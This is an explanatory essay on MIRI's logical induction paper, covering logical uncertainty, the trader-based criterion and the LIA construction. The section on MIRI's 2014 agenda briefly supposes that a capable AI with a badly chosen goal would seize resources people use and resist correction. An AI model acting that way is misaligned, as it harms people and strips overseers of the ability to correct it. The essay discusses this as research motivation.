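# Logical induction: a theorem that can be checked and a relevance to AI alignment that is hard to check

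## Uncertainty about mathematical facts and why alignment researchers studied it

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, all of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their main result is a theorem that an algorithm can do this with probabilities that have many of the properties one would want from a careful reasoner. The algorithm is far too slow to use, but MIRI hoped the work would contribute to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems, including very capable ones, pursue what their designers or users intend.

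People who worry about advanced AI care about the probability of unproved theorems partly because of a gap in ordinary probability theory.

### Two ways of not knowing

Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a computer with an input wire and an output wire. An observer who knows which algorithm the computer runs can still be unsure of the output. The input may depend on a coin toss the observer did not see, or the algorithm may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, which the observer has never worked out.

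Uncertainty about how a coin landed is empirical, because someone has to look at the coin to find out. Logical uncertainty is about facts that follow from what a person already knows but has not had time to work out. The 87,653rd digit of pi is an example, since the definition of pi fixes every digit and a person with enough patience could calculate it. Most practical situations involve both kinds of uncertainty.

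People deal with logical uncertainty all the time, often sensibly. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out that most people would give each possible value of the 10^100th digit of pi a probability of about 1/10. Yet that digit is not random, and nobody has even proved that the ten digits occur equally often in pi. Yuan's other example is a very large number N that might be prime. Before anyone tries any divisors, a reasonable estimate of the probability that N is prime is 1/ln N, or roughly 1 in 230 for a hundred-digit number.

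Mathematicians also revise their opinions about famous conjectures. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, Garrabrant and colleagues felt tempted to put more faith in the twin prime conjecture, the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. They wanted a principled way to decide how much more, which standard probability theory does not provide.

### Why ordinary probability theory has no room for the digit

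Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, looks like the right tool. What stands in the way is a very elementary law. If A implies B, then

Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B).

The law is hard to quarrel with, since every situation in which A holds is also one in which B holds.

Now let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. Then φ is a theorem, and a theorem follows from any statement, including "1 + 1 = 2". By the law above, Pr(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ Pr(φ). The left side is 1, so the right side must be 1 too. If φ is false, the same argument applied to "not φ" gives Pr(φ) = 0. Either way, the sensible answer, 1/10, breaks the law. A perfect Bayesian is as sure of every theorem as of 1 + 1 = 2, however long the theorem's shortest proof is. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, which means knowing all the logical consequences of whatever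 one believes. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

Yuan reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. An assignment of probabilities is coherent if logical truths get probability 1, equivalent statements get equal probabilities, and Pr(A) always equals Pr(A and B) plus Pr(A and not B). Yuan credits the logician Haim Gaifman with a theorem that every coherent assignment giving a theory's axioms probability 1 amounts to a probability distribution over the theory's models, the mathematical structures in which the axioms hold. A provable statement holds in every model, so it gets probability 1. A coherent reasoner can therefore be unsure only about statements that the axioms neither prove nor disprove, so it cannot be unsure about the digits of pi.

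The problem also affects empirical questions. The Alignment Forum's *Logical Uncertainty* explains that to judge how strongly an observation supports a hypothesis, a Bayesian needs the probability of the observation given the hypothesis, and so must know what the hypothesis implies. A physicist may need years to derive a new theory's predictions, but the Bayesian picture assumes they are known immediately.

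One repair is to suspend the law until the reasoner has proved that A implies B. The philosopher Ian Hacking made a proposal of this kind in 1967, and the computer scientist Paul Christiano made another in 2014. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this only allows the reasoner to be unsure. Someone who has not yet computed the digit may now choose a probability of 1/10 or 9/10, and the relaxed rule does not favour the first.

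### Dutch books

A classic argument for obeying the laws of probability, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s, relies on betting. It treats a probability as a price, so a person who gives a statement probability p is willing to buy or sell, for p dollars, a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Suppose this person gives 60% to rain tomorrow and 60% to no rain. A bookie can sell them both tickets for $1.20 in total. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the customer loses 20 cents whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and the argument is that a rational person's probabilities should not expose them to one. This is persuasive for bets on the weather, because the bookie can exploit the customer's inconsistent prices without having to forecast the weather.

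Now suppose the customer prices φ, the claim about the digit of pi, at 10 cents, and the bookie has computed the digit and found a 7. The bookie buys a ticket for 10 cents and is certain to collect a dollar. This is also a Dutch book under de Finetti's definition, because the digit is 7 in every possible state of the world and the customer always loses. But here the customer's prices had no visible flaw, and the bookie's only advantage was a calculation the customer had not done. The philosopher Ellery Eells observed in 1990 that this makes the standard implausibly strong, since a bookie needs only one logical fact that the customer lacks. Only a logically omniscient customer would be safe from every such bookie.

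Hacking and Eells concluded that the standard should be weaker. Garrabrant and colleagues followed this suggestion and, very roughly, required protection only against betting strategies that an efficient algorithm can produce.

In 2016, researchers had not agreed on what a weaker standard should achieve, which Garrabrant and colleagues regard as a major obstacle in the whole subject. Writers on logical uncertainty had mostly listed things that a good reasoner should do, and the paper gathers seventeen such requirements. For instance, a good reasoner should give a probability of about 10% to the claim that some far-off digit of pi is a 7. If two claims about a program's output exclude each other, their probabilities should add up to no more than 1, even before anyone has run the program. About 30% of the claims given a probability of 30% should turn out true. These requirements rest only on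 intuition, so someone with different intuitions could draw up a different list.

### MIRI and its agenda of 2014

This history has little to do with AI safety. The connection came through MIRI, which began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the Longterm Wiki. On 23 December 2014 the institute published a research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, and announced it in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They expected that such systems would not be aligned by default. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a very capable system with a badly chosen goal would have an incentive to take resources that people use and to resist correction.

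The agenda lists six research topics. Two are how to design systems that tolerate their programmers' mistakes and how a system could learn what people value. The other four, including logical uncertainty, concern reasoning and decision-making in general. A later edition is titled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, and "agent foundations" has become the name for research aimed at exact mathematical accounts of reasoning and decision-making, in the hope of making advanced AI understandable.

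Soares and Fallenstein illustrate logical uncertainty with a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A real reasoner can know every part of the machine and still not know where the ball will come out. An AI system is in the same position whenever it considers the consequences of a plan or the effects of running a piece of software. If nearly all of its reasoning is of this kind, its reliability depends on how well it reasons under logical uncertainty, and in 2014 nobody could define what reasoning well under logical uncertainty meant. Fallenstein's *Beneficial Smarter-than-human Intelligence*, the abstract of a talk to physicists, says that probability theory offers a principled framework for uncertainty about the physical environment, but that no similar framework existed for uncertainty about the outputs of deterministic computations. MIRI's *New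 report* (2015), which announced a companion paper on the topic, describes a better theory of logical uncertainty as necessary for building highly reliable artificial reasoners.

The problem is most acute for a system that designs its own successor. If the successor is smarter, the designer cannot predict everything it will do, because a designer that could would already be as smart as the successor. The designer may know the successor's code completely, but it still has to decide whether to trust the successor based on incomplete reasoning about what that code will do. The agenda treats this as a separate topic, "Vingean reflection", named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, but it is also a high-stakes case of logical uncertainty.

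Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of general intelligence before anyone built such systems, though they did not expect the theory to yield a usable program. They compared it to the theory behind computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described perfect play as a search through the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can search the whole tree, but with his description, programmers know what a practical shortcut should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein thought that testing a system would not be enough. They cite an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm, tasked with producing an oscillator, turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The experimenters had not foreseen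 that solution, and a smarter system could be expected to find stranger ones.

A capable AI system will almost certainly face logical uncertainty, but it is much less clear that its builders need a theory of it. People reason about unproved statements without one, and Soares and Fallenstein allow that poorly understood heuristics might be enough to produce a superintelligent system. They doubt, however, that such a system could be aligned. They support this with the chess analogy, the oscillator and an appeal to caution, which together are a reason to investigate but fall well short of a demonstration. They also concede that a theory of logical uncertainty could help people build intelligent systems whether or not they are aligned, though they expected it to help far more with aligned ones.

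The agenda has a short section on the possibility that the work proves irrelevant. It argues that all work done in advance runs this risk, and that starting early is wiser than trying to develop the theory at the last minute. This is a fair reply to someone who demands certainty, but it doesn't show how likely the work is to matter or whether the same people could have done something more useful. MIRI's priorities have since changed. The institute and its agent foundations researchers parted ways in 2024 (*MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter*, 2024), and MIRI now publishes policy memos and commentary on AI news.

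### The paper and the questions it raises

MIRI released *Logical Induction* on 12 September 2016. A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, appeared in the proceedings of TARK 2017, a conference on theoretical aspects of rationality and knowledge held in Liverpool that July. The shorter version omits the proofs for lack of space and refers readers to the full paper.

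In MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2016), Soares called himself "cautiously optimistic" that logical inductors, the paper's term for the new kind of reasoner, would improve the understanding of problems related to alignment. He gave the example of an AI system that is meant to learn what a person wants by watching what they do, and that sees the person make a losing move at chess. If the system models people as perfect Bayesians, who see every consequence of every move, it should conclude that the person wanted to lose. A better model would allow for a player who knows the rules and the position but has failed to work out what follows. Logical induction might supply an idealised version of that model, though Soares did not claim that it already had.

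The same announcement includes a request for corrections and an address to send them to. A reader who doubted a proof could check it line by line, write in, and expect the matter to be settled. But if a reader doubted that the chess example would ever lead to a safer AI system, it is hard to see what either side could have written to settle the point.

Logical induction raises two questions. The first is whether the theorems follow from the definitions and axioms. The second is whether having the result makes advanced AI more likely to be aligned. Research of this kind needs answers to both, but one may take longer to answer than the other and so limit how quickly the research progresses.

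## The logical induction criterion and the algorithm that meets it

Garrabrant and colleagues say that a market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to that process. Almost every word in this sentence has a technical meaning. These terms require quite a few definitions, but each is elementary, and the proof that an algorithm can meet the criterion then takes only about eight pages.

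### Prices

Logical induction starts with a formal language that can express claims about numbers and computer programs. A pricing is a computable function that gives each sentence of the language a fraction between 0 and 1. As in the Dutch book argument, this number is both a probability and the price in dollars of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true. A market is a computable sequence of pricings P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, one for each day. If Pₙ(φ) = 0.75, then on day n anyone may buy or sell shares of φ for 75 cents each.

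So far nothing forces the prices to be sensible. A market may price "1 + 1 = 2" at 3 cents for a year, or price a sentence and its negation at 90 cents each. The criterion excludes a bad market only if traders can exploit it.

The paper's algorithm produces pricings called belief states, in which all but finitely many sentences have price 0, so a reasoner can write a belief state down as a finite list. Garrabrant and colleagues compare a sequence of belief states to a large spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a new column that the reasoner fills in each day. The entries are explicit, so the entry for a fact that the reasoner could work out but hasn't yet may be wrong.

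### Proved sentences and the worlds they leave open

A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, each containing the one before. In the standard example, Dₙ consists of all theorems of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest picturing a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. The process is slow, and a good reasoner should give high prices to sentences long before they appear in it.

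Worlds provide a way to value traders' shares in sentences that nobody has proved yet. A world is any assignment of "true" or "false" to all the sentences of the language. It is propositionally consistent if it respects the meanings of "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". For instance, it must make "A or B" true exactly when it makes at least one of A and B true. Propositional consistency treats equations and statements of the form "there is an x such that …" as indivisible units and ignores what is inside them. A world is plausible on day n if it is propositionally consistent and makes every sentence in Dₙ true.

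This is a deliberately weak kind of consistency. "The 87,653rd digit of pi is even" and "the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd" contradict each other, but seeing that takes some arithmetic. A plausible world can make both true until the deductive process releases sentences that rule that world out. But no plausible world makes both A and "not A" true, because the contradiction is visible in the form of the two sentences.

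The requirement is weak so that a program can check it. Given a finite list of sentences, a program can go through every way of marking them true or false and find which ways are still plausible. No program can do the same for full consistency with arithmetic, because that would require working out in advance what the axioms imply. But if the deductive process eventually releases all the theorems of arithmetic, the worlds that remain plausible forever are exactly the ones consistent with arithmetic.

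### Trading strategies

A trader is a rule that supplies a formula each day for converting market prices into an order to buy or sell shares. The existence proof depends on traders supplying these formulas rather than fixed orders.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the permitted formulas expressible features. They consist of the prices of particular sentences on particular days, up to and including the current day, together with rational numbers. The permitted operations are addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two quantities, and taking a reciprocal of the form 1/max(1, x), which avoids any division by zero. An example is

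max(0, P₆(φ) − P₇(ψ)).

This comes to 0.3 if φ cost 50 cents on day 6 and ψ costs 20 cents on day 7, and to 0 if ψ costs more than φ did. Each permitted operation is continuous, so every expressible feature is too, which means that a small enough change in the prices changes the result only slightly.

A trading strategy for day n names finitely many sentences φ₁, …, φₖ and attaches an expressible feature ξ₁, …, ξₖ to each. The feature gives the number of shares to buy, and a negative number means a sale. Because the trader pays the market price, the whole transaction is

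T = ξ₁·(φ₁ − Pₙ(φ₁)) + … + ξₖ·(φₖ − Pₙ(φₖ)),

where each bracket stands for one share bought at the current price. Someone who buys three shares of φ at 40 cents and sells two shares of ψ at 30 cents pays 60 cents on balance, and then holds −0.6 + 3φ − 2ψ. At the market's own prices, any such trade is worth exactly zero. A trader can therefore gain only if the prices are wrong.

Prices can be inconsistent with each other regardless of whether any particular sentence is true. One strategy in the paper compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, in an amount equal to the difference. Suppose φ costs 50 cents and "not not φ" costs 60. The strategy buys a tenth of a share of φ for 5 cents and sells a tenth of a share of "not not φ" for 6 cents. The two sentences are true in the same plausible worlds, so the shares cancel and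 the trader keeps 1 cent. The trader doesn't need to know whether φ is true, or even what it is about. Garrabrant and colleagues think this is an important reason their approach works. In older methods that combine the advice of many experts, each expert has to make predictions about the world, whereas a trader can specialise in correcting one kind of mistake.

A trader is an infinite sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. It is efficiently computable if some program, given n, produces the strategy for day n in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in n. If the bound is n³, for example, the program has up to a million steps on day 100 and a billion on day 1,000. Polynomials are mostly a convenient choice. In the conference version of the paper, Garrabrant and colleagues say that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition. A stricter limit, such as n² steps, would give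 a less capable market that takes less time to run.

### Exploitation

The definition of beating the market uses a trader's net worth, which is its cash plus the value of its shares. The value of the shares depends on the world.

The paper describes a trader who knows some arithmetic and doubts a conjecture that the market prices highly. The trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes) at 98 cents. The net cost is $2.47. The trader's net worth then depends on the world as follows.

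| "1 + 1 = 2" | Goldbach's conjecture | Net worth |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | $0.53 |
| true | false | $1.53 |
| false | true | −$6.47 |
| false | false | −$5.47 |

Before the deductive process releases "1 + 1 = 2", all four rows are plausible. Afterwards, only the first two are, and the trader is guaranteed a profit even though nobody has settled Goldbach's conjecture.

For the definition of exploitation, one collects all such valuations over all days into a single set:

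{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W is a world plausible on day n }.

Here W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) is the trader's net worth in the world W after n days of trading. A trader exploits the market if this set is bounded below but not bounded above. In other words, the trader's possible losses never exceed some fixed amount, but its possible gains have no limit.

Suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader buys one share every day, and the deductive process releases the sentence on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50. In the plausible worlds where the sentence is false, the shares are worthless and the trader's net worth is −$4.50, which is the lowest it ever gets. From day 10 on, every plausible world values each share at $1, so the trader's net worth is $5 on day 10 and $500 on day 1,000. The trader exploits the market because its net worth never falls below −$4.50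 but keeps growing by 50 cents a day without limit.

A trader can also exploit a market without owning shares in a provable sentence. Let φ and ψ be sentences that arithmetic can neither prove nor refute, but suppose it can prove "φ or ψ". The simplest such pair is an undecidable sentence and its negation. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once the deductive process has released "φ or ψ", every plausible world makes at least one of the two true, so at least ten of the shares are worth $1 each. The holding −5 + 10φ + 10ψ is then worth at least $5 in every plausible world, although no proof will ever show which shares are worth $1. If the market leaves those prices unchanged, the trader can exploit it by repeating the purchase indefinitely.

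The lower bound excludes traders who win only by staking more and more. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader who buys 10 shares of a sentence when the price is low and sells them when it is high, then does the same with 100 shares, then 1,000, making a profit each round. But while the trader holds each batch, there may be a plausible world in which the sentence is false and the whole batch is worthless. These potential losses grow without limit, so the trader doesn't exploit the market. A trader who never held more than one share at a time would exploit the same price swings.

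In slides for a talk in August 2016, a few weeks before the paper came out, Garrabrant and colleagues stated the criterion as one implication. For every efficiently computable trader, if the minimum plausible worth is greater than −∞, then the maximum plausible worth must be less than +∞. This is much more forgiving than the ban on Dutch books, which a single certain loss violates. A market that meets the criterion can lose money to many traders, as long as no efficiently computable trader that risks only a limited amount can win an unlimited amount from it.

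### A sentence about its own price

Continuity is required because of a problem with self-reference. A program computes the market's prices, and the language can describe programs, so it contains sentences about those prices. One of them, built with a standard technique of Gödel's, is a sentence χ that is true if and only if its own price on day n is below 50 cents.

No price for χ is correct. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and each share is worth $1. If the price is 50 cents or more, χ is false and each share is worth nothing. A trader who buys one share in the first case and sells one in the second gains at least 50 cents either way. With a new sentence of this kind every day, the trader could exploit any market, and the criterion would be impossible to meet.

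The trader's strategy buys a whole share at 49.999 cents and sells a whole share at 50 cents, but an expressible feature must be continuous, so it cannot jump like this. A similar strategy that is permitted buys one share at any price up to 49 cents, sells one share at any price from 51 cents, and in between buys 100 × (0.50 − price) shares, with the price in dollars. It therefore buys half a share at 49.5 cents and sells half a share at 50.5 cents. At exactly 50 cents it does nothing, so the market can set that price and lose nothing to this trader. A steeper strategy would make the transition over a narrower range of prices, but any continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

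Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on how precisely traders can observe the prices. For each strategy, a small enough shift in the prices barely changes the order. They think some such limit is unavoidable if a market is to have accurate beliefs about itself, and suggest that it may be a general way for reasoners with limited resources to avoid the classic paradoxes.

The paper also proves how any logical inductor prices such sentences. For a fixed rational p between 0 and 1, let the nth sentence be "the price of this sentence on day n is below p". Its price on day n approaches p as n grows. If p is 0.8, the price comes so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side of 80 cents it will fall on, and over suitable long stretches about 80% of the sentences are true. The paper compares this to a person whose friend owns a very precise brain scanner and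 asks how likely it is that the person will assign this very claim a probability below 80% at ten o'clock tomorrow. Growing confident that the claim is true gives the person a reason to doubt it, and growing confident that it is false gives them a reason to believe it. They end up so close to 80% that they cannot tell whether the scanner will show a probability below 80%.

### The existence theorem and the search for prices

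The main result, Theorem 3.6.1, is that every deductive process has a computable sequence of belief states that satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to that process. Logical inductors therefore exist for Peano arithmetic, set theory, and any other theory whose axioms a program can list.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove the theorem by constructing such an algorithm, which they call LIA. They first solve an easier problem with a subroutine called MarketMaker, which protects a market against one trader whose formula for the day is already known.

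Suppose the market has only one sentence, priced at p dollars, and two traders. Anna thinks the sentence is worth about 90 cents and orders 0.9 − p shares, while Ben thinks it is worth about 30 cents and orders 0.3 − p. They can be treated as a single trader who orders 1.2 − 2p shares, which is zero when the price is 60 cents. At that price, Anna buys 0.3 of a share for 18 cents, Ben sells the same amount, and the market neither gains nor loses, whether or not the sentence is true.

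With many sentences the problem is harder, because the order for one sentence may depend on the prices of all the others. MarketMaker's solution rests on an adjustment rule that maps each list of prices to a new list:

new price of φ = old price of φ + number of shares of φ ordered at the old prices,

with the result cut off at 0 and at 1. The rule raises the price of whatever the trader wants to buy and lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell. It is odd to add a number of shares to a price, as the paper admits, but the sum only has to move in the right direction.

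If the strategy involves k sentences, a list of prices is a point in a k-dimensional cube. The adjustment rule is a continuous map from the cube to itself because the trader's orders vary continuously with prices. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that every such map has a fixed point, which here is a list of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At these prices, if the trader orders no shares of φ, it cannot gain on φ. If it buys φ, the price must already be $1, since otherwise the rule would raise it. Buying at $1 cannot make a profit, because a share never pays more than that. If the trader sells φ, the price must already be $0, and selling for nothing cannot make a profit. So the trader gains nothing on any sentence in any world.

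Brouwer's theorem shows that a fixed point exists without giving a way to find it, and its coordinates may be irrational numbers, which a belief state cannot contain. MarketMaker therefore uses an approximation. It tries one list of fractions after another until it finds one at which the trader's gain is at most 2^(−n) dollars in every world. It can check each list in finite time because the strategy mentions only finitely many sentences, so there are only finitely many combinations of true and false to consider. The search always succeeds eventually. The trader's greatest possible gain is at most zero at the fixed point and varies continuously with the prices, so it stays below 2^(−n) dollars at all prices close enough to the fixed point, and some lists of fractions are that close.

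On day 1, then, the trader can gain at most 50 cents, on day 2 at most 25 cents, on day 3 at most 12.5 cents, and so on, so its total gains never reach $1. MarketMaker can enforce this limit without using any facts about logic or any output from the deductive process. It only needs the trader's formula in advance, which is why traders must submit formulas instead of orders.

### Limiting each trader's losses

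The market has to withstand every efficiently computable trader, and there are infinitely many of them. The algorithm combines them into one trader and runs MarketMaker against it. Simply adding the traders together would not work, because one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's unlimited gains. The combined trader might then make no profit even though one of its members was exploiting the market.

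A subroutine called Budgeter prevents this. Given a trader and a budget of b dollars, it leaves the trader's trades unchanged unless the trader could lose more than its budget in some plausible world. For each plausible world, it calculates how much of the budget the trader has left and how much the day's trade would lose. If the loss would be greater than what is left, Budgeter scales down the entire trade until the trader can afford it in every plausible world. Suppose the budget is $5, and in one world the trader has lost $3 so far and would lose another $4 today. It has $2 left, so Budgeter halves the trade, or reduces it further if another world requires that. If a trader has already lost its whole budget in some world that was plausible at the time, Budgeter permanently stops it from trading.

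A day's possible loss depends on that day's prices, which MarketMaker has not chosen yet, so the scaling factor must also be a permitted formula. It has the form 1/max(1, loss ÷ money left), which is why the definition of expressible features includes reciprocals of this kind.

Garrabrant and colleagues show that the budgeted trader's plausible net worth never falls below −b, and that Budgeter does not change the trades of a trader who would have stayed above −b without it. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses by definition, so with a large enough budget it trades exactly as before and still exploits the market. Nobody can tell in advance how large a budget it needs, so the construction includes every whole-dollar budget.

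Budgeter is the only subroutine that consults the deductive process directly, though individual traders may run parts of that process for themselves. If the process releases a sentence that a trader has been betting heavily against, the worlds in which the bet would have won are no longer plausible, and the trader may have little or nothing left to trade with. The construction doesn't depend on what the sentences mean, so they could be serial numbers. In the paper's illustration, the algorithm receives only a stream of announcements such as "#92305 or #19666 is true".

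### Combining all the traders

To combine the efficiently computable traders, an algorithm has to be able to list them, but no program can decide whether an arbitrary piece of code will always finish within a polynomial number of steps. The standard solution is to list all pairs of a program and a polynomial. For a given pair, the algorithm runs the program on day n for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program has produced a valid strategy by then, the algorithm uses it, and otherwise the trader does nothing that day. Every pair behaves like an efficiently computable trader, and the list includes all such traders.

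The subroutine TradingFirm adds up these traders with rapidly shrinking weights. It includes the kth trader on the list from day k onwards, once for every budget b, and multiplies its trades by 2^(−k−b):

firm's trade on day n = sum over all k and b of 2^(−k−b) × (trader k's trade with budget b).

On day n, only the first n traders take part, but each appears with infinitely many budgets. The computation is still finite. The algorithm can calculate an upper limit on what a trader could have lost so far, and Budgeter leaves the trade unchanged for all budgets above that limit, so the algorithm can sum those terms with the formula for a geometric series.

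The weights keep the firm's losses small. Even if every trader lost everything at every budget, the firm would lose only $2, the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b. Now suppose that trader number 10 exploits the market with a budget of $5. Its weight is 2^(−15), or 1/32,768. When it has gained a million dollars, it has contributed about $30 to the firm, and the others have lost at most $2. The firm's gains grow without limit as the trader's do, so if any efficiently computable trader exploits the market, the firm also exploits it.

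### Why no trader can exploit the result

On each day n, LIA runs TradingFirm, which produces a trading formula based on past prices. MarketMaker then chooses new prices so that this formula gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. Those prices are LIA's belief state for the day.

The proof is now a short argument by contradiction. Suppose some efficiently computable trader exploited LIA's prices. Then TradingFirm would exploit them too, and its plausible net worth would grow without limit. But MarketMaker keeps TradingFirm's total gains below $1, so no efficiently computable trader exploits the prices, and LIA is a logical inductor. The slides by Garrabrant and colleagues describe this as a balance in which the market sets its prices so that the traders in the pool mostly trade with one another and take little of the market's money, and the pool expands until every trader has joined it.

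The same inequalities give only a weak guarantee over any fixed period. The firm gains less than $1 and the other traders can have cost it at most $2, so trader k with budget b can gain up to 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars without contradicting the proof. For trader number 10 with a budget of $5, that is $98,304. If this trader has noticed an error in the prices that earns it 10 cents a day, the proof allows the error to last for 983,040 days. The limit may be far longer for a trader further down the list, and a trader's position depends only on the arbitrary order in which the programs are listed. The market may do much better than these upper limits in practice, but the theorem guarantees only that every such error eventually stops being profitable.

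### Runtime and convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues do not give a running time for LIA. They chose their definitions for clarity rather than speed, and the running time depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. But it will be very long. If the day's strategy involves twenty sentences and MarketMaker considers only prices in whole cents, there are more than 10^40 lists of prices to try, and MarketMaker has to check each list it tries against about a million combinations of true and false. The permitted error also halves every day, so MarketMaker may have to search ever finer fractions.

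People have nonetheless written the algorithm as a working program. *Logical induction in Python*, a page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, describes an implementation whose author put simplicity ahead of efficiency. Its sample output shows that early prices can be crude. After one update, "the sky is blue" has a price of 1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" has a price of 0, although the first implies the second. This does not violate the criterion, which allows any mistakes over a finite number of days.

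Better programming could reduce the running time somewhat, but no logical inductor for a theory like Peano arithmetic can run in polynomial time. The self-referential sentences show why. Suppose a program could compute each day's prices in polynomial time. An efficient trader could run that program before placing an order to find out whether today's self-referential sentence will be priced below 50 cents. If so, the trader submits the fixed order "buy one share", and if not, "sell one share". A fixed order does not depend on the price, so it is trivially continuous, and it earns at least 50 cents. The trader keeps its risk small by waiting for the deductive process to settle each sentence before trading on another, and so it exploits the market. A logical inductor must therefore do more computation than any of the traders it has to withstand. The same argument shows why the criterion must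 limit the traders' computing time, since no computable market could withstand every computable trader.

The price of a provable sentence approaches $1, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable rule can bound how long this takes for every sentence. Such a rule would take any sentence and any margin of error and give a day after which the sentence's price, if the sentence is provable, always stays within that margin of $1. The result applies to every logical inductor over a theory that can describe computer programs. Garrabrant and colleagues also expect a trade-off between the time an inductor spends on each day's prices and the number of days the prices take to settle, but they leave its exact form as an open problem.

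To see why, suppose there were such a rule. Given any sentence, one could search for a proof of it and, at the same time, for a day on which its price is lower than the rule allows for a provable sentence. If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds. If it is not, the second succeeds, because the criterion also implies that the price of an unprovable sentence settles somewhere below $1. One would therefore learn in a finite time whether the sentence is provable. But logicians have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can decide this for every sentence of such a theory. So although the price of every theorem approaches $1, there is no general way to calculate how long to wait before a low price shows that a sentence has no proof.

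## What the theorems guarantee and what checking the proofs settles

The logical induction criterion is stated only in terms of traders and their profits. Garrabrant and colleagues derive from it that prices settle, that the prices of theorems rise toward $1, and that the price of a claim like "this far-off digit of pi is a 7" settles near 10 cents. For each property, they suppose that the prices have some lasting flaw and describe an efficiently computable trader who would exploit it. No such trader can exploit a logical inductor, so its prices cannot have the flaw.

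### Prices settle down

The price of every sentence φ converges to a limit, written P∞(φ) (Theorem 4.1.1). If some sentence's price did not converge, there would be two levels, say 40 and 60 cents, such that the price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could then buy at the low level and sell at the high one forever.

This rule jumps between buying and selling, and a careless trader might keep accumulating shares. The trader in the proof avoids both problems. It starts to buy when the price falls below 45 cents, buys more as the price falls further, and owns one whole share by the time the price reaches 40 cents. It starts to sell above 55 cents and has sold everything by 60. Each round trip earns at least 10 cents. The trader never owns more than one share, so its net worth never falls below −50 cents. The price levels are written into its program, so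 it doesn't have to predict when the price will turn. Nobody needs to know the right levels in advance, because the criterion rules out exploitation by every efficient trader, including the one that uses them.

Similar traders show that the limiting prices are coherent. If the price of a provable sentence settled at 95 cents, a trader who bought one share every day after the proof appeared would earn 5 cents a day forever. If φ and ψ exclude each other, the price of "φ or ψ" must settle at the sum of their prices, or a trader could keep profiting by buying the cheaper side and selling the other. So a logical inductor is logically omniscient in the limit. Ordinary probability theory assumes this omniscience, which makes it unsuitable for a reasoner with limited time.

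However, coherence in the limit is not hard to achieve. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that an algorithm Abram Demski published in 2012 already had this property. Getting only the theorems right in the limit is even easier, because a reasoner can price every sentence at $0 and raise the price to $1 when it finds a proof. The important question is therefore how good the prices are before a proof is found.

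### Getting ahead of the proofs

Theorem 4.2.1 (provability induction) applies to any sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that an efficient program can write down, even if the program can't prove them. It guarantees that the price of φₙ on day n approaches $1 as n grows.

Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms cannot prove that it does so on every input. Let φₙ be the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Each φₙ is quick to write down, but proving it by running the program may take far more than n days. The price of φₙ on day n still approaches $1 as n grows.

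The trader behind this result waits until the day's sentence costs less than 90 cents. It buys one share, holds it until the deductive process confirms the sentence, and gains at least 10 cents. Then it repeats the process. It never has more than 90 cents at risk, so if the price fell below 90 cents infinitely often, the trader would exploit the market. The same argument works for any level below $1. The paper compares the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the next ones.

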